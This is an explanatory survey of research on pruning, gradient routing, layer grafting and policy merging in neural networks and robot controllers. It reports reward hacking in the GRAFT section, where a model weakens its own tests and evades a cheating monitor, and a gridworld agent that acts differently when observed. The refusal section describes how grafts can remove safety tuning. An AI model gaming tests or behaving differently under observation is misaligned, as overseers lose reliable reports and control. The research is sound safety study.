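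The group then deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first family's composite subtask. Even after they had deleted as many as they could without losing that subtask, a little more training often restored some ability on the second family. Some neurons were important to both families, although the families had no positions in common. The amount of sharing varied widely between training runs, and in some networks pruning completely removed ability on the second family.

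More training before pruning made the separation cleaner. The group trained the network on the wanted subtask with a penalty called group lasso, which adds up the size of each neuron's list of weights:

R(θ) = Σ over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights).

A neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds 5 to the penalty. Training can lower the total by shrinking whole neurons to zero, which concentrates the wanted skill in the neurons that remain. After this step, no level of pruning recovered the second family.

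Pruning also made better small models than distillation. For recognising handwritten even digits, the group started from a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons and required at least 97% accuracy. At a given size, pruned networks generally needed fewer training examples. With fewer than 25 hidden neurons, distillation and training from scratch could not reliably reach 97%, but pruning could.

Researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B and retrained it on Python files. They compared the pruned models with small models trained from scratch and others distilled from an 8-billion-parameter Llama. At a given size, the pruned models needed much less data to predict code equally well.

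But choosing what to prune made little difference in the end. In one test, the group removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the dimensions in the residual stream, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. After 5,365 training steps, the model with carefully chosen deletions matched the original loss of about 1.3, while a model with random deletions had a loss of 1.301.

Python ability may be spread throughout the model, with no separate "Python neurons" to keep. Alternatively, the method may have chosen the wrong parts to keep. Its quick estimate of each part's importance had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured effect for neurons, but only 0.05 for residual stream dimensions. Michaud and colleagues also did not test what else the pruned Llama models could do, so their results show that pruning can preserve a skill efficiently, but not that it removes a language model's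 other behaviours.

### Skills that build on other skills

A skill can be hard to extract because it shares parts of the network with unrelated skills, or because it depends on related ones. In a larger version of the puzzle, Michaud and colleagues used four simple subtasks with four positions each, and a composite subtask covering all 16. Of 40 networks trained on the simple and composite subtasks together, 27 learned the composite one within 2 billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite subtask alone did.

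The likely explanation is that the network first learns the four simple answers and then combines them, which is far easier than finding a rule for 16 positions directly. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster than those with one, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the composite skill needs the neurons for the simple skills as well as those that combine them, so extracting it means extracting the simple skills too, and deleting a simple skill would break it.

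The puzzle is contrived, as the group points out, but language models show signs of similar dependence. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that abilities such as mathematics and programming depend heavily on small sets of attention heads, but that some "universal heads" are critical to many abilities. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) describes translation models cut from larger models whose layers contain many alternative subnetworks. The parts that remained seemed to support following instructions and formatting output as well as translation. An unwanted behaviour that relied on such general-purpose parts could be hard to keep out of an extracted subnetwork.

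Parts of a network can also interfere with each other. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) switched off up to three attention heads in each of three small language models, choosing a different set for each of four tasks. This raised SmolLM3's arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5% on questions they had not used to choose the heads. The other eleven combinations of model and task improved by 1.3 to 6.3 points.

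A small theoretical model shows how deleting a head can improve a network's performance on one task. Suppose two tasks share an input u, which is always 1 or −1. The first task should ignore u, and the second should multiply it by a. If a single network has to use the same multiplier for both, the best compromise is a/2, which gives a squared error of a²/4 on each task. Deleting the head that holds this multiplier lowers the first error to 0 but raises the second to a². Such a deletion can therefore seriously damage other skills, including behaviour that the developer wants to keep.

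### A small change to a large skill

The tiny masks are compatible with the failed extractions because a graft contains only what fine-tuning changed. For example, suppose a neuron has four weights, each receiving an input of 1. If fine-tuning makes one large change and two small ones, the mask selects only the large one.

| Version | Weights | Neuron's sum |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50, −0.20, 0.80, 0.10 | 1.20 |
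| Fine-tuned | 0.51, −0.20, 0.79, 0.60 | 1.70 |
| Graft: other weights from the base | 0.50, −0.20, 0.80, 0.60 | 1.70 |
| Extraction: other weights set to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0.60 | 0.60 |

One weight reproduces the effect of fine-tuning only if the other three are present. Panigrahi and colleagues made the same comparison in RoBERTa. Without retraining, the model failed at the task when they set the weights outside the mask to zero instead of their base values, even when the mask kept 90% of the weights. Classifying film reviews also requires the ability to process English, which the model learned before fine-tuning.

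The 0.01% figure therefore measures the size of the adjustment and is only weak evidence about the size of the skill. A graft, like a task vector and for the same reasons, should work best in a host with the same base model as the donor. It can leave out an unwanted behaviour that the donor learned during fine-tuning if that behaviour depends on other weights, but it can't remove one that the host already has.

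### Training a network to keep skills apart

Gradient routing avoids the search for a skill's location by choosing the location before training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list showing how to adjust every weight to lower the loss. Gradient routing multiplies this list by a mask that depends on the example's label. In its simplest form, the update is

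change in θ = −η · mask(x) ⊙ gradient(x),

where η sets the size of the step. For an example about viruses, the mask might be 1 for a reserved group of neurons and 0 everywhere else. The whole network still helps to produce the output, but only the reserved neurons learn from the example. Deleting them after training should remove most of what the network learned about viruses.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a language model with 0.7 billion parameters by routing 20 word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on virology papers (by 1.69). The researchers then briefly retrained the model on ordinary text to repair it and tried to restore its virology knowledge with two documents. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original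 level on virology, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. The gap was almost as large when they left the 20 routed fragments out of the measurement, so the neurons had stored more than those fragments.

The researchers call this spread "absorption". Once the reserved neurons have learned something useful about a topic, they also help predict related unlabelled examples. This reduces the training pressure on the rest of the network to learn the topic separately.

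In another experiment, the group separated two behaviours of a game-playing agent. The agent moved around a small grid and could reach either a diamond, which the researchers wanted, or a ghost, which they did not. They could check which one it had reached in only some of the games, and the agent could see when a square was under observation. An agent trained with ordinary penalties learned to avoid ghosts under observation and to seek nearby ghosts otherwise. Gradient routing trained the diamond and ghost behaviours into separate parts of the network, so the researchers could use the diamond part alone. With checks on 5% of squares, this worked about as well as the other methods with six times as many checks. However, the grid world is very simple, and the method works only if the remaining part behaves sensibly by itself.

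### The cost in performance

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced the damage to other skills by masking the gradients of the weights directly. Cloud's group had previously masked the signals that pass between layers, which also distorts learning elsewhere. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and routed biology articles to one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 neurons in each layer. After they deleted these parts, the model's general knowledge matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation.

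The removal was also hard to reverse. Restoring the knowledge took 350 steps of further training on biology, the same as for a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. With a method that suppresses knowledge after training, the knowledge returned after only 50 steps.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. In the paper, these subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run produces a model whose owner can switch each subject on or off, whereas filtering the data would require a separate run for each combination of subjects.

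The researchers measured performance as a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same loss. In a test with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on general material and 0.95 on the topics it kept, while models trained on filtered data scored 0.96 on both. GRAM was clearly better at removing subjects when only half of the training data had labels. Its ratio on those subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which let the unlabelled examples through.

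A ratio of 0.60 is still far from zero, partly because general language ability helps a model predict text on any subject. Roland and colleagues found that the gap between kept and removed subjects widened in larger models. They measured only how well the models predicted text, and do not know whether later training, such as safety tuning, would strengthen or erode the separation. They also warn that heavily overlapping abilities may be impossible to separate.

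### Keeping a skill and deleting a habit of cheating

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about separating a skill from an unwanted behaviour. It studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The method is called GRAFT, but it does not use the mask-based grafts described above.

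GRAFT adds two sets of neurons, called "retain" and "forget", to a trained model and freezes the rest. A monitor checks the model's attempts for cheating. Attempts it flags train only the forget neurons, and the others train both sets. The researchers also train the retain neurons alone, usually with separate problems that offer no chance to cheat. At the end, they delete the forget neurons.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code along with a test for that code. It could cheat by weakening the test, and the monitor detected only the crudest way of doing this. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped using that trick, but in about 26% of its attempts it removed a rule from the test, which the monitor could not detect. The model trained with GRAFT cheated in up to 38% of attempts before the deletion and almost never afterwards.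 On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, it also solved about 16 percentage points more than the starting model, similar to the best alternative methods. Without routing, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after the same neurons were deleted.

A second experiment trained Qwen3-32B on recorded programming sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, but only a fifth of those were labeled. When the researchers told the finished model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 new tasks. A model trained only on honest sessions cheated on about 30% of them, and both models solved a similar number of tasks. Without that instruction, models trained with most of the methods rarely cheated, and GRAFT without routing solved more tasks than the full method. The researchers trained only one model per method, so small differences mean little.

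Removing the forget neurons can take away some of the wanted skill or leave some of the cheating. Honest attempts also train these neurons, so they may learn part of the wanted skill. In six simpler environments, GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than penalties did. If the model cheats in every attempt, it has no honest attempts to learn from. Cheating can also remain if what the forget neurons learn from flagged attempts does not generalize to the kinds of cheating that the monitor misses.

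Ward and colleagues did not move the retain neurons to another model. Since these neurons are added to a frozen base, a developer could try attaching them to another copy of that base, much like a LoRA adapter. The donor's developer would need to have trained the skill with routing, using a monitor that could recognise at least some of the unwanted behaviour.

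## Grafting the layers that reasoning training changed

The mask-based grafts of Panigrahi and colleagues changed a few thousand scattered weights. Copying whole layers is coarser and needs no search over individual weights, but each copied layer replaces everything the host learned there with everything the donor learned there. In November 2026, Lee, Yu and colleagues reported in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* that copying one block of neighbouring layers from reasoning models into instruction-tuned models raised the instruction-tuned models' mathematics scores by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, without any training. The effect varied widely between models, and the study did not test safety.

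### Finding the span

Lee and colleagues used six sets of models from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each set had a base model and two models descended from it, an instruction-tuned host trained to follow users' requests and a reasoning model that served as the donor. The Qwen and Llama donors had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The Ministral donors had been fine-tuned and then trained with reinforcement learning.

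To see which layers reasoning training had reorganised, the group borrowed a method from brain imaging. They ran the base model and the donor on the same 87 mathematics problems and recorded activations at 11 points in every layer, which makes 308 points in a model with 28 layers. They then compared every pair of points within a model using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each point, let K be a table showing how alike its activations are for every pair of tokens, measured from their average. The similarity of points A and B is

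CKA(A, B) = Σ K_A·K_B / √(Σ K_A² · Σ K_B²),

where the sums run over all entries of the tables. The score is 1 when both points show the same pattern of similarities between tokens, and close to 0 when the two patterns have nothing in common.

The next step treats these scores as a map for a random walk that moves more often between similar points. The slowest-fading pattern in the walk gives each point a coordinate, and points with similar connections get similar coordinates. The group rotated the donor's coordinates to fit the base model's as closely as possible and averaged them within each layer. The displacement of layer ℓ is then

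|Δ_ℓ| = |g_ℓ(donor) − g_ℓ(base)|,

where g_ℓ is the layer's average coordinate.

After smoothing these values over three layers, the group selected the longest run of layers whose smoothed values were at least 70% of the highest. If eight layers had smoothed values of 2, 3, 8, 10, 9, 7, 4 and 2, the selected run would be the third to the sixth. For Llama, the run included 15 of the 32 layers, so the group raised the threshold to 85% for that model, which left eight. The final spans covered 15% to 35% of each network, and all began at least 40% of the way through.

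### Gains and losses

The graft replaces every weight in the span with the donor's and leaves the other layers unchanged. Lee and colleagues tested it on the same 87 problems from MATH-500 and on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder American contest with 30 problems a year. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after grafting, averaged over three runs. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Host | Layers copied | 87 problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
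|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 16–24 of 26 | 78.9 → 82.8 | 26.7 → 35.8 | 13.1 → 25.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 12–18 of 28 | 78.2 → 78.9 | 11.9 → 17.5 | 10.0 → 17.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 25–31 of 34 | 83.1 → 83.9 | 35.6 → 43.1 | 27.2 → 29.7 |
| Llama 8B | 15–22 of 32 | 41.0 → 47.9 | 5.0 → 3.1 | 0.8 → 1.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 25–31 of 48 | 74.3 → 78.2 | 14.2 → 19.4 | 13.3 → 17.2 |
| Ministral 14B | 16–21 of 40 | 86.2 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 47.5 | 31.4 → 35.6 |

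The average gains were 3.2, 4.2 and 5.1 points. The 95% confidence intervals all exclude zero, but they reflect only the variation between runs on the same problems, so they understate the uncertainty about new problems. Individual results are less stable. Ministral 14B lost 0.6 points on AIME 2024 in the main test but gained 6.9 points in a second test that placed the instructions differently in the prompt. Llama lost accuracy on AIME 2024 in both tests.

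Five of the six hosts improved by 0.7 to 3.6 points on the 413 MATH-500 problems not used to choose the spans, while Ministral 14B lost 1.0 point. Where the donor was much better than the host, the graft closed only about a tenth to a fifth of the gap. For example, the Llama host solved 50.1% of these problems, the grafted model 53.8% and the donor 86.0%.

The grafts did limited damage to the hosts' existing abilities. Models grafted with the chosen span still solved 91.9% of the problems their hosts had solved, compared with 82.2% for models given grafts of equal width that did not overlap that span. This difference was largest in Llama, which kept 80.1% of its solved problems with the chosen span and 56.1% with grafts elsewhere. Models grafted with the chosen span also solved 18.1% of the problems their hosts had missed, compared with 10.0% for the other grafts. Some of the losses are probably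 due to chance, because the models' output is partly random and an unmodified host would also miss some of the problems it had solved on a second attempt.

### Whether the chosen span is special

In all 18 combinations of host and benchmark, the chosen span scored higher than the average of the other positions tested. On average, grafts that did not overlap the chosen span lowered accuracy.

The chosen span was not where the weights had changed most. Across layers, the median rank correlation between displacement and the relative size of the weight change was close to zero (−0.014). Grafting the layers with the largest weight changes did worse than grafting the chosen span in all 18 comparisons, by 7.1 points on average. This is a weak baseline, though, because in four of the six models those layers were at the start of the network, where grafts tend to do badly. A span from the middle of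 the network is a better test, and finding it requires no analysis. In one model, the middle span was the same as the chosen span. In the other five, the chosen span did better in 13 of 15 comparisons, by 6.8 points on average over all 15.

Results from a seventh model, OLMo 3 7B, were less clear. Lee and colleagues copied seven layers at a time from its reasoning-trained version into its base model, at 13 positions. Ten improved accuracy on the 87 problems. The chosen layers, 8–14, added 8.0 points, but layers 22–28 added 11.5, and with them the model still solved more of the problems it had solved before grafting. The base model alone solved only about 35 of the 87 problems, so it had more to gain from almost any reasoning-trained layers.

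Which span is chosen also depends on the procedure. When the group used AIME problems to locate the spans, the grafts beat grafts at random positions in only three of six models for the 2024 problems and one of six for 2025. Comparing the donor with the host instead of with the base model moved the spans to entirely different layers in all three Ministral models. The group did not test those exact spans, but grafts that overlapped them did worse.

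*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) supports the general location, reporting that removing middle and deep layers causes the sharpest losses on school mathematics problems. *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (2025) instead conjectures that reasoning depends mainly on the output projection, one weight table found in every attention block. If so, copying a span of layers would move only some of the relevant tables, which might help explain why the grafts closed so little of the gap.

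### What else moved

Reasoning training makes a model's solutions longer, and on average the grafts did too, but length alone did not explain the gains. Lee and colleagues made five of the unmodified hosts continue their solutions by adding the word "Wait" whenever they stopped early. On AIME 2024 this lowered Qwen 14B's accuracy from 13.6% to between 10% and 11%, while the graft raised it to 22.2%. But on the 87 easier problems, Ministral 8B and 14B did slightly better with the shorter of two forced lengths than with the graft.

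To measure how far a graft moved the host towards its donor, the group compared the models' next-token probabilities on solutions the donor had written:

R = 1 − D(donor, grafted model) / D(donor, host),

where D is the total difference in probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). An unmodified host scores 0 and the donor scores 1. On the 87 problems the score was 0.70 for Qwen 7B, between 0.14 and 0.35 for three other hosts, and negative for Ministral 8B and 14B, whose predictions had moved away from the donor's. Ministral 8B nevertheless gained 7.5 points on AIME 2024. A graft can therefore improve a host without making it behave more like the donor.

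Grafts from the three donors that had imitated DeepSeek-R1 helped almost only on AIME problems that the donor could solve itself. The Ministral grafts also helped on problems that neither donor nor host had solved. This roughly fits a result in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025). Steering base models recovered about 76% of the improvement from reinforcement learning but only 11% of the improvement from imitation, which suggests that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. The comparison is loose because the Ministral donors were trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning.

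Grafts rarely transferred the donor's mistakes. Lee and colleagues looked at problems where the donor had a characteristic wrong answer that the host did not share. In Qwen 7B, the host that had moved furthest towards its donor, the share of responses with the donor's wrong answer rose from about 2% to 8% on AIME 2024 and to 6% on AIME 2025. No other host showed a rise of more than three points. These figures come from only 8 and 13 problems, respectively.

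Grafting mostly did not transfer factual knowledge. Five of the donors scored 7.6 to 21.8 percentage points higher than their hosts on trivia questions, but the grafted models' scores remained closer to the hosts'. Across all six grafted models, grafting changed trivia accuracy by between −5.0 and +2.8 points.

A test with a medical version of Llama showed that a span of layers can transfer much of a skill without being necessary for it. Copying layers 13–18 of the medical model into its instruction-tuned parent raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two thirds of the way to the medical model's 73.0%. But the medical model still scored 73.8% after its own layers 13–18 were replaced with the parent's. The other layers could evidently make up for the loss, so removing a transferable span from a donor may not remove the skill.

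### Joining networks with an adapter

Lee and colleagues could copy layers directly because donor and host shared a base. Earlier researchers wanted to join networks whose layers did not fit together, and trained a small adapter to connect them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Network Transplanting*, worked with image classifiers that each recognised one kind of mammal. They took the first five layers of a cat network, for example, and the later layers of a dog network, froze both parts, and trained only an adapter h between them so that

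g_dog(h(x)) ≈ g_cat(x),

where x is the output of the cat network's early layers and g stands for each network's later layers.

The frozen upper layers pass little useful training signal down to the adapter. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the adapter to match how strongly the original network's outputs responded to changes in x. With 100 training images, the joined networks averaged 7.1% error, compared with 15.7% when the adapter was trained in the ordinary way. With ten images, both methods had errors of about 39%. The original networks' errors ranged from 0.6% to 4.1%.

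The paper also reports an error of only 1.75% with no training samples in an easier test, where a one-layer adapter reconnected two parts of the same network after the signals between them were shuffled. A three-layer adapter failed this test, with an error of 49.9% on a yes-or-no task.

Researchers now call this kind of joining model stitching, and use it mainly to study whether one network's later layers can use the output of another's early layers. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) found that even with a close match at the join, the final outputs could still differ, particularly when the join came early in the network. *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (2026) goes further than an adapter by training the donor layers and one host layer on each side. With three donor layers in GPT-2, this trains about 28.5% of the weights, which is closer to partial fine-tuning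 than to a graft.

### Copying single weight tables

Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, copied individual weight tables instead of whole layers and did no training. They ran two related models on mathematics problems, ranked the tables by how much the average size of their outputs differed between the models, and copied the top 8 to 128 from the stronger model into the weaker one.

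This reportedly doubled a small Phi model's accuracy from 6% to 12%, or from three correct answers to six on a 50-question test. Both models had only 32 tokens for each answer, too few to write out most solutions. With 512 tokens, the number of correct answers in the Phi family rose from 18 to 20. Copying tables from an instruction-tuned Gemma model into its base raised the base's score from three correct answers to seven, while the donor had 15.

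For each answer length, Yoon and colleagues tried five values for the number of tables on the same 50 questions and reported the best score. Picking the best of five scores on so few questions means luck could account for much of the gain. Lee and colleagues chose their spans without looking at graft accuracy, repeated the main tests three times and used held-out problems, so their smaller relative gains are better evidence that copying weights can transfer a skill.

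### Predicting whether a graft will work

Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, tested whether similarity between donor and host at the join could predict whether a graft will work before a developer builds and tests it. Han made donors by disturbing chosen layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B to different degrees, then copied those layers into fresh copies of the model. A graft counted as successful if the model's perplexity stayed below twice its original level, and 64% of the 135 grafts succeeded.

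CKA predicted success fairly well. When one successful graft and one failed graft were picked at random, the successful one had the higher CKA about 79% of the time. Grafts with low CKA almost always failed. But grafts near the output failed even with a CKA of about 1.00, which Han attributes to late layers turning small mismatches into large changes in the output. Lee and colleagues saw similar failures. Copying layers 24–30 of the finished OLMo reasoning model into its base cut the number of correct answers from about 35 to 12.

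Two layers can have high CKA similarity and still not be interchangeable, because CKA ignores the order and rotation of neurons, while the next layer depends on them. In the two-neuron networks from the first section, the input (1, −1) gives hidden activations of (1, 0) in network B and (0, 1) in network A. The activations are the same apart from their order, so the CKA between them is 1. But B's output weights are 2 and 3, so replacing B's hidden layer with A's changes the output from 2 to 3. Han found the same problem in a damaged language model. Training restored its internal CKA with the original to about 0.99, but its perplexity remained 100 to 10,000 times worse.

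Other comparisons support the same conclusion. In a pair of particle physics classifiers, *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) found that rising CKA had little visible effect on how much one network's later layers could extract from the other's signals. *KLAS* (2026) chooses where to join models by comparing the next-token predictions read from each layer. This reflects what the rest of the network has to use more closely than CKA does. Joins chosen this way between Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters scored slightly better than joins chosen by layer count.

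Han's donors were damaged copies of the host, so none of the grafts could add a skill, and the results show only when a graft is likely to break a model. A donor identical to the host would be perfectly similar but add nothing, and Lee and colleagues got their best results with layers that reasoning training had reorganised. A good predictor of improvement would probably have to measure both how usefully the donor differs from the host inside the grafted span and how closely it fits at the edges.

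### Refusal

Lee and colleagues measured performance in mathematics, trivia, text prediction and medical knowledge, but not refusal of harmful requests or any other safety behaviour. Yoon and colleagues and Han did not measure safety behaviour either.

The copying rule is a reason to test how a graft affects refusal. A graft removes all of the host's safety tuning within the grafted span, which covers 15% to 35% of the layers, and keeps all of it elsewhere. Plain averaging halves the safety tuning in every layer. The graft's effect on refusal depends on how much the replaced layers contribute to it.

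Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, similarly copied weights from safety-tuned models into related models without that tuning, to find which weights produce refusals. One recipient was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the donor in Lee and colleagues' Qwen 7B set. On three sets of 30 harmful prompts, copying in all the feed-forward weights (the part of each layer that processes every token separately) restored 17 to 27 refusals per set, while copying in the attention weights restored 2 to 10. The feed-forward graft also made the model refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts.

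In both model pairs that Zong and colleagues studied, the most effective single block for restoring refusals was the feed-forward weights of layers 8–11. Neither the Qwen 7B span (12–18) nor the Llama span (15–22) includes those layers, which is mildly reassuring. But copying the second half of the Qwen model's layers restored at least as many refusals as copying the first half. In five of six searches, adding more safety-tuned blocks sometimes reduced refusal. *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic* (2026) found that safety was spread more widely across layers. For most of the layers tested, returning just that layer of a merged model to its base values lowered the model's safety scores.

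Other effects of fine-tuning may be in different layers. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that a change in how the language model Apertus judged the authorship of textbook summaries came from its first eight layers. A graft in the middle of the network could therefore leave some of the host's behaviour intact and disturb the rest, and a mathematics score would not show which behaviours had changed. Lee and colleagues offer their grafted models on request, so other researchers could compare how often the host, donor and grafted model give harmful responses without repeating the original work.

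## Reusing parts of a control policy in another robot or environment

A control policy is the function a robot or game-playing agent uses to choose its next action. It takes an observation o, such as a camera image and the robot's joint angles, and gives a probability for each possible action a, written π(a | o). After the robot acts, the policy receives a new observation, and the loop repeats, often hundreds of times in one task. Most current policies are neural networks, so researchers have tried to move skills between them by recombining or merging their weights. Some recombined policies work on real robot arms, but plain merges of several robot skills often fail completely.

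### Why a policy fails on a different robot

Training ties a policy to one body, one set of sensors and one range of tasks. A network that controls three joints outputs three motor commands, which is too few for an arm with four joints. Even if the number of joints matches, the same commands move a longer arm's gripper to a different place. Moving a camera changes the whole image, and a new task changes which action is right for the same image.

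*Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) reports a simulated test in which researchers trained policies on a UR5 industrial arm and then replaced it with a Fanuc arm. The paper's design kept a high success rate, but policies that represented actions in other ways failed completely until they were trained further.

A policy can avoid part of this problem by outputting gripper positions instead of joint angles, since ordinary software can then calculate the joint angles for each arm. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) moved such a policy from a six-joint arm to a seven-joint one without changing its weights, and its average success rate fell from 63.9% to 62.2%.

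### Separate modules for the robot and the task

Devin, Gupta and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer*, split the network in two. For robot r and task k, the policy computes

action = f_r(g_k(o_task), o_robot).

The task module g_k converts the camera image or object positions into a short list of numbers. The robot module f_r combines this list with the joint angles to produce motor commands. For three robots and four tasks, seven modules can be combined into twelve policies.

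The researchers trained many combinations of robot and task together, with every policy for the same robot sharing one robot module. A robot module could still learn a separate code for each task, which would make it useless with a new task. To discourage this, they kept the list of numbers passed between the modules short and switched off random parts of it during training.

In one simulation, three arms learned to reach for blocks of four colours. The group left one of the twelve arm and colour combinations out of training, a four-link arm reaching for the black block, and then assembled a policy for it from existing modules. Over four test positions, the arm ended an average of 0.08 to 0.28 units from the block, compared with 1.65 to 2.41 units when it used the task module for another colour. Recombining modules also worked for pushing a block but failed for pulling a drawer, although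 the assembled policy then learned to pull the drawer faster than a new network did.

### Stitching modules from separate training runs

Modules trained separately usually don't work together. In *Policy Stitching*, Jian, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that even two training runs with the same robot and task produce different internal representations, which are roughly rotated or mirrored versions of each other. A robot module from one run therefore responds incorrectly to the output of a task module from the other.

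Their solution describes each situation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference situations, called anchors. If e is the task module's output for the current situation and e₁ to e₁₂₈ are its outputs for the anchors, the robot module receives

r = (cos(e, e₁), cos(e, e₂), …, cos(e, e₁₂₈)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists. Suppose one run gives e = (0.6, 0.8), with two anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The similarities are 0.6 and 0.8. A second run that rotates everything by 90 degrees gives e = (−0.8, 0.6), with anchors at (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the similarities are again 0.6 and 0.8.

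The group used this method to make a UR5 arm push a cube. One existing combination was the normal arm pushing a cylinder, and the other was the same arm with its fifth joint locked, pushing the cube. The recombination took five steps:

1. Train an ordinary policy for each of the two combinations in simulation.
2. Run both policies, sort the situations they encounter into 128 clusters, and take the situation nearest the centre of each cluster as an anchor.
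3. Train a new modular policy for each combination, using the same anchors for both.
4. Join the cube module from the locked arm's policy to the robot module from the normal arm's policy.
5. Run the stitched policy on the real arm.

Without further training, the stitched policy touched the cube in all 20 trials and pushed it to the goal in 40% of them. When stitched without the anchors, it touched the cube in 75% of trials and never pushed it to the goal. After more training in simulation and five hours on the real arm, the success rates were 90% with anchors and 60% without.

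Results in simulation were much weaker. Over eight combinations, stitched policies succeeded in 2% to 27% of trials before further training, and the version without anchors did better than the anchored one in three. Some successes required no skill. In one combination, a network with no modular design succeeded in 8.4% of trials without ever touching the object, presumably because the object sometimes started close enough to its goal. In the five harder combinations, the anchored policies did little or no better than that network, though they touched the object far more often.

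The method also has to be planned before training, because both policies must train with the same anchors. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) instead estimates a direct map from one trained policy's internal representations to another's. *R3L* (2024) extends the anchor approach to camera images, which Jian and colleagues' version could not handle.

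### Merging a robot model with its earlier self

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn images and a written instruction into movements. They typically have a vision encoder, a language model and an "action expert" that produces motor commands. Developers adapt them to a new task with perhaps 50 or 100 demonstrations, but the adapted model often loses older skills and fails when the scene changes slightly.

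In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reduced both problems by taking a weighted average of the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. They tested this method, RETAIN, on a real Franka arm that learned to wipe a whiteboard and to put plates in a rack. Ordinary fine-tuning methods succeeded in 70% to 80% of trials in the familiar setting, but only 30% to 50% with new objects, backgrounds or camera positions. In these new settings, RETAIN succeeded in nearly 80% of whiteboard trials and over 60% of plate trials. It also did about as well as the original model on 44 other tasks. The group chose the proportions for the average using one unfamiliar scene and tested them on two others.

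In simulation, averaging only the language model's weights worked about as well as averaging all the weights. Merging helped more on unfamiliar scenes when the original model was trained on more robot data, so it seems to restore general abilities that fine-tuning had weakened. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) uses a related merge to recover a robot model's ability to describe what it sees.

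### Merging several robot skills

Combining models fine-tuned for different tasks is much harder. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MergeVLA*, added together the task vectors of four versions of OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion weights. Each version had learned one group of tabletop tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. The separate models averaged 76.5%, but the merged model scored 0% on all four groups.

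Fu and colleagues found two causes. The fine-tuning changes to the language model interfered with each other, and about three quarters of the weights were useful to only one task. In a second, smaller model, the action experts were also an obstacle. Developers had trained them from scratch, so they had no common base, and their last layers differed most.

MergeVLA therefore gives each task a mask over the merged changes. If τ is the task's own change to a weight and τ_merged is the merged change, the mask keeps the merged change only when

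|τ| > 0.6·|τ_merged − τ|.

With τ = 0.3 and τ_merged = 0.5, the right side is 0.12 and the change stays. With τ_merged = −0.4, it rises to 0.42 and the weight returns to its base value. The method also removes the self-attention layers from the action expert and keeps a separate final block for each task. A routing step uses the first camera images to pick the mask and block.

The merged model averaged 90.2% on LIBERO, compared with 96.7% for separate models of the same design. The gap was wider on the longest tasks, where the merged model scored 79.4% and the separate models scored 95.0%. On a real SO101 arm, both the merged and the separate models succeeded in 90% of trials across three cube tasks.

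Merging policies trained on different robot bodies required keeping more of the network separate for each task. In a simulation, three two-armed robots each had a different task, one of which was to hand a block from one arm to the other. The merged model never completed this handover when each task had its own final two network blocks. When each task had its own final three, the model succeeded in 38% of trials, close to the 46% achieved by the specialist model for that task.

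In *Train Together or Merge Later?*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) traced many failures to the action interface, the part of the model that converts between physical movements and internal numbers. Suppose a model multiplies its input by an internal weight h and then by an output scale d. One expert has h = 1 and d = 1, and another has h = ½ and d = 2, so both return the input unchanged. Averaging the two experts gives h = ¾ and d = 1½, so the merged model's movements are 9/8 of the correct size.

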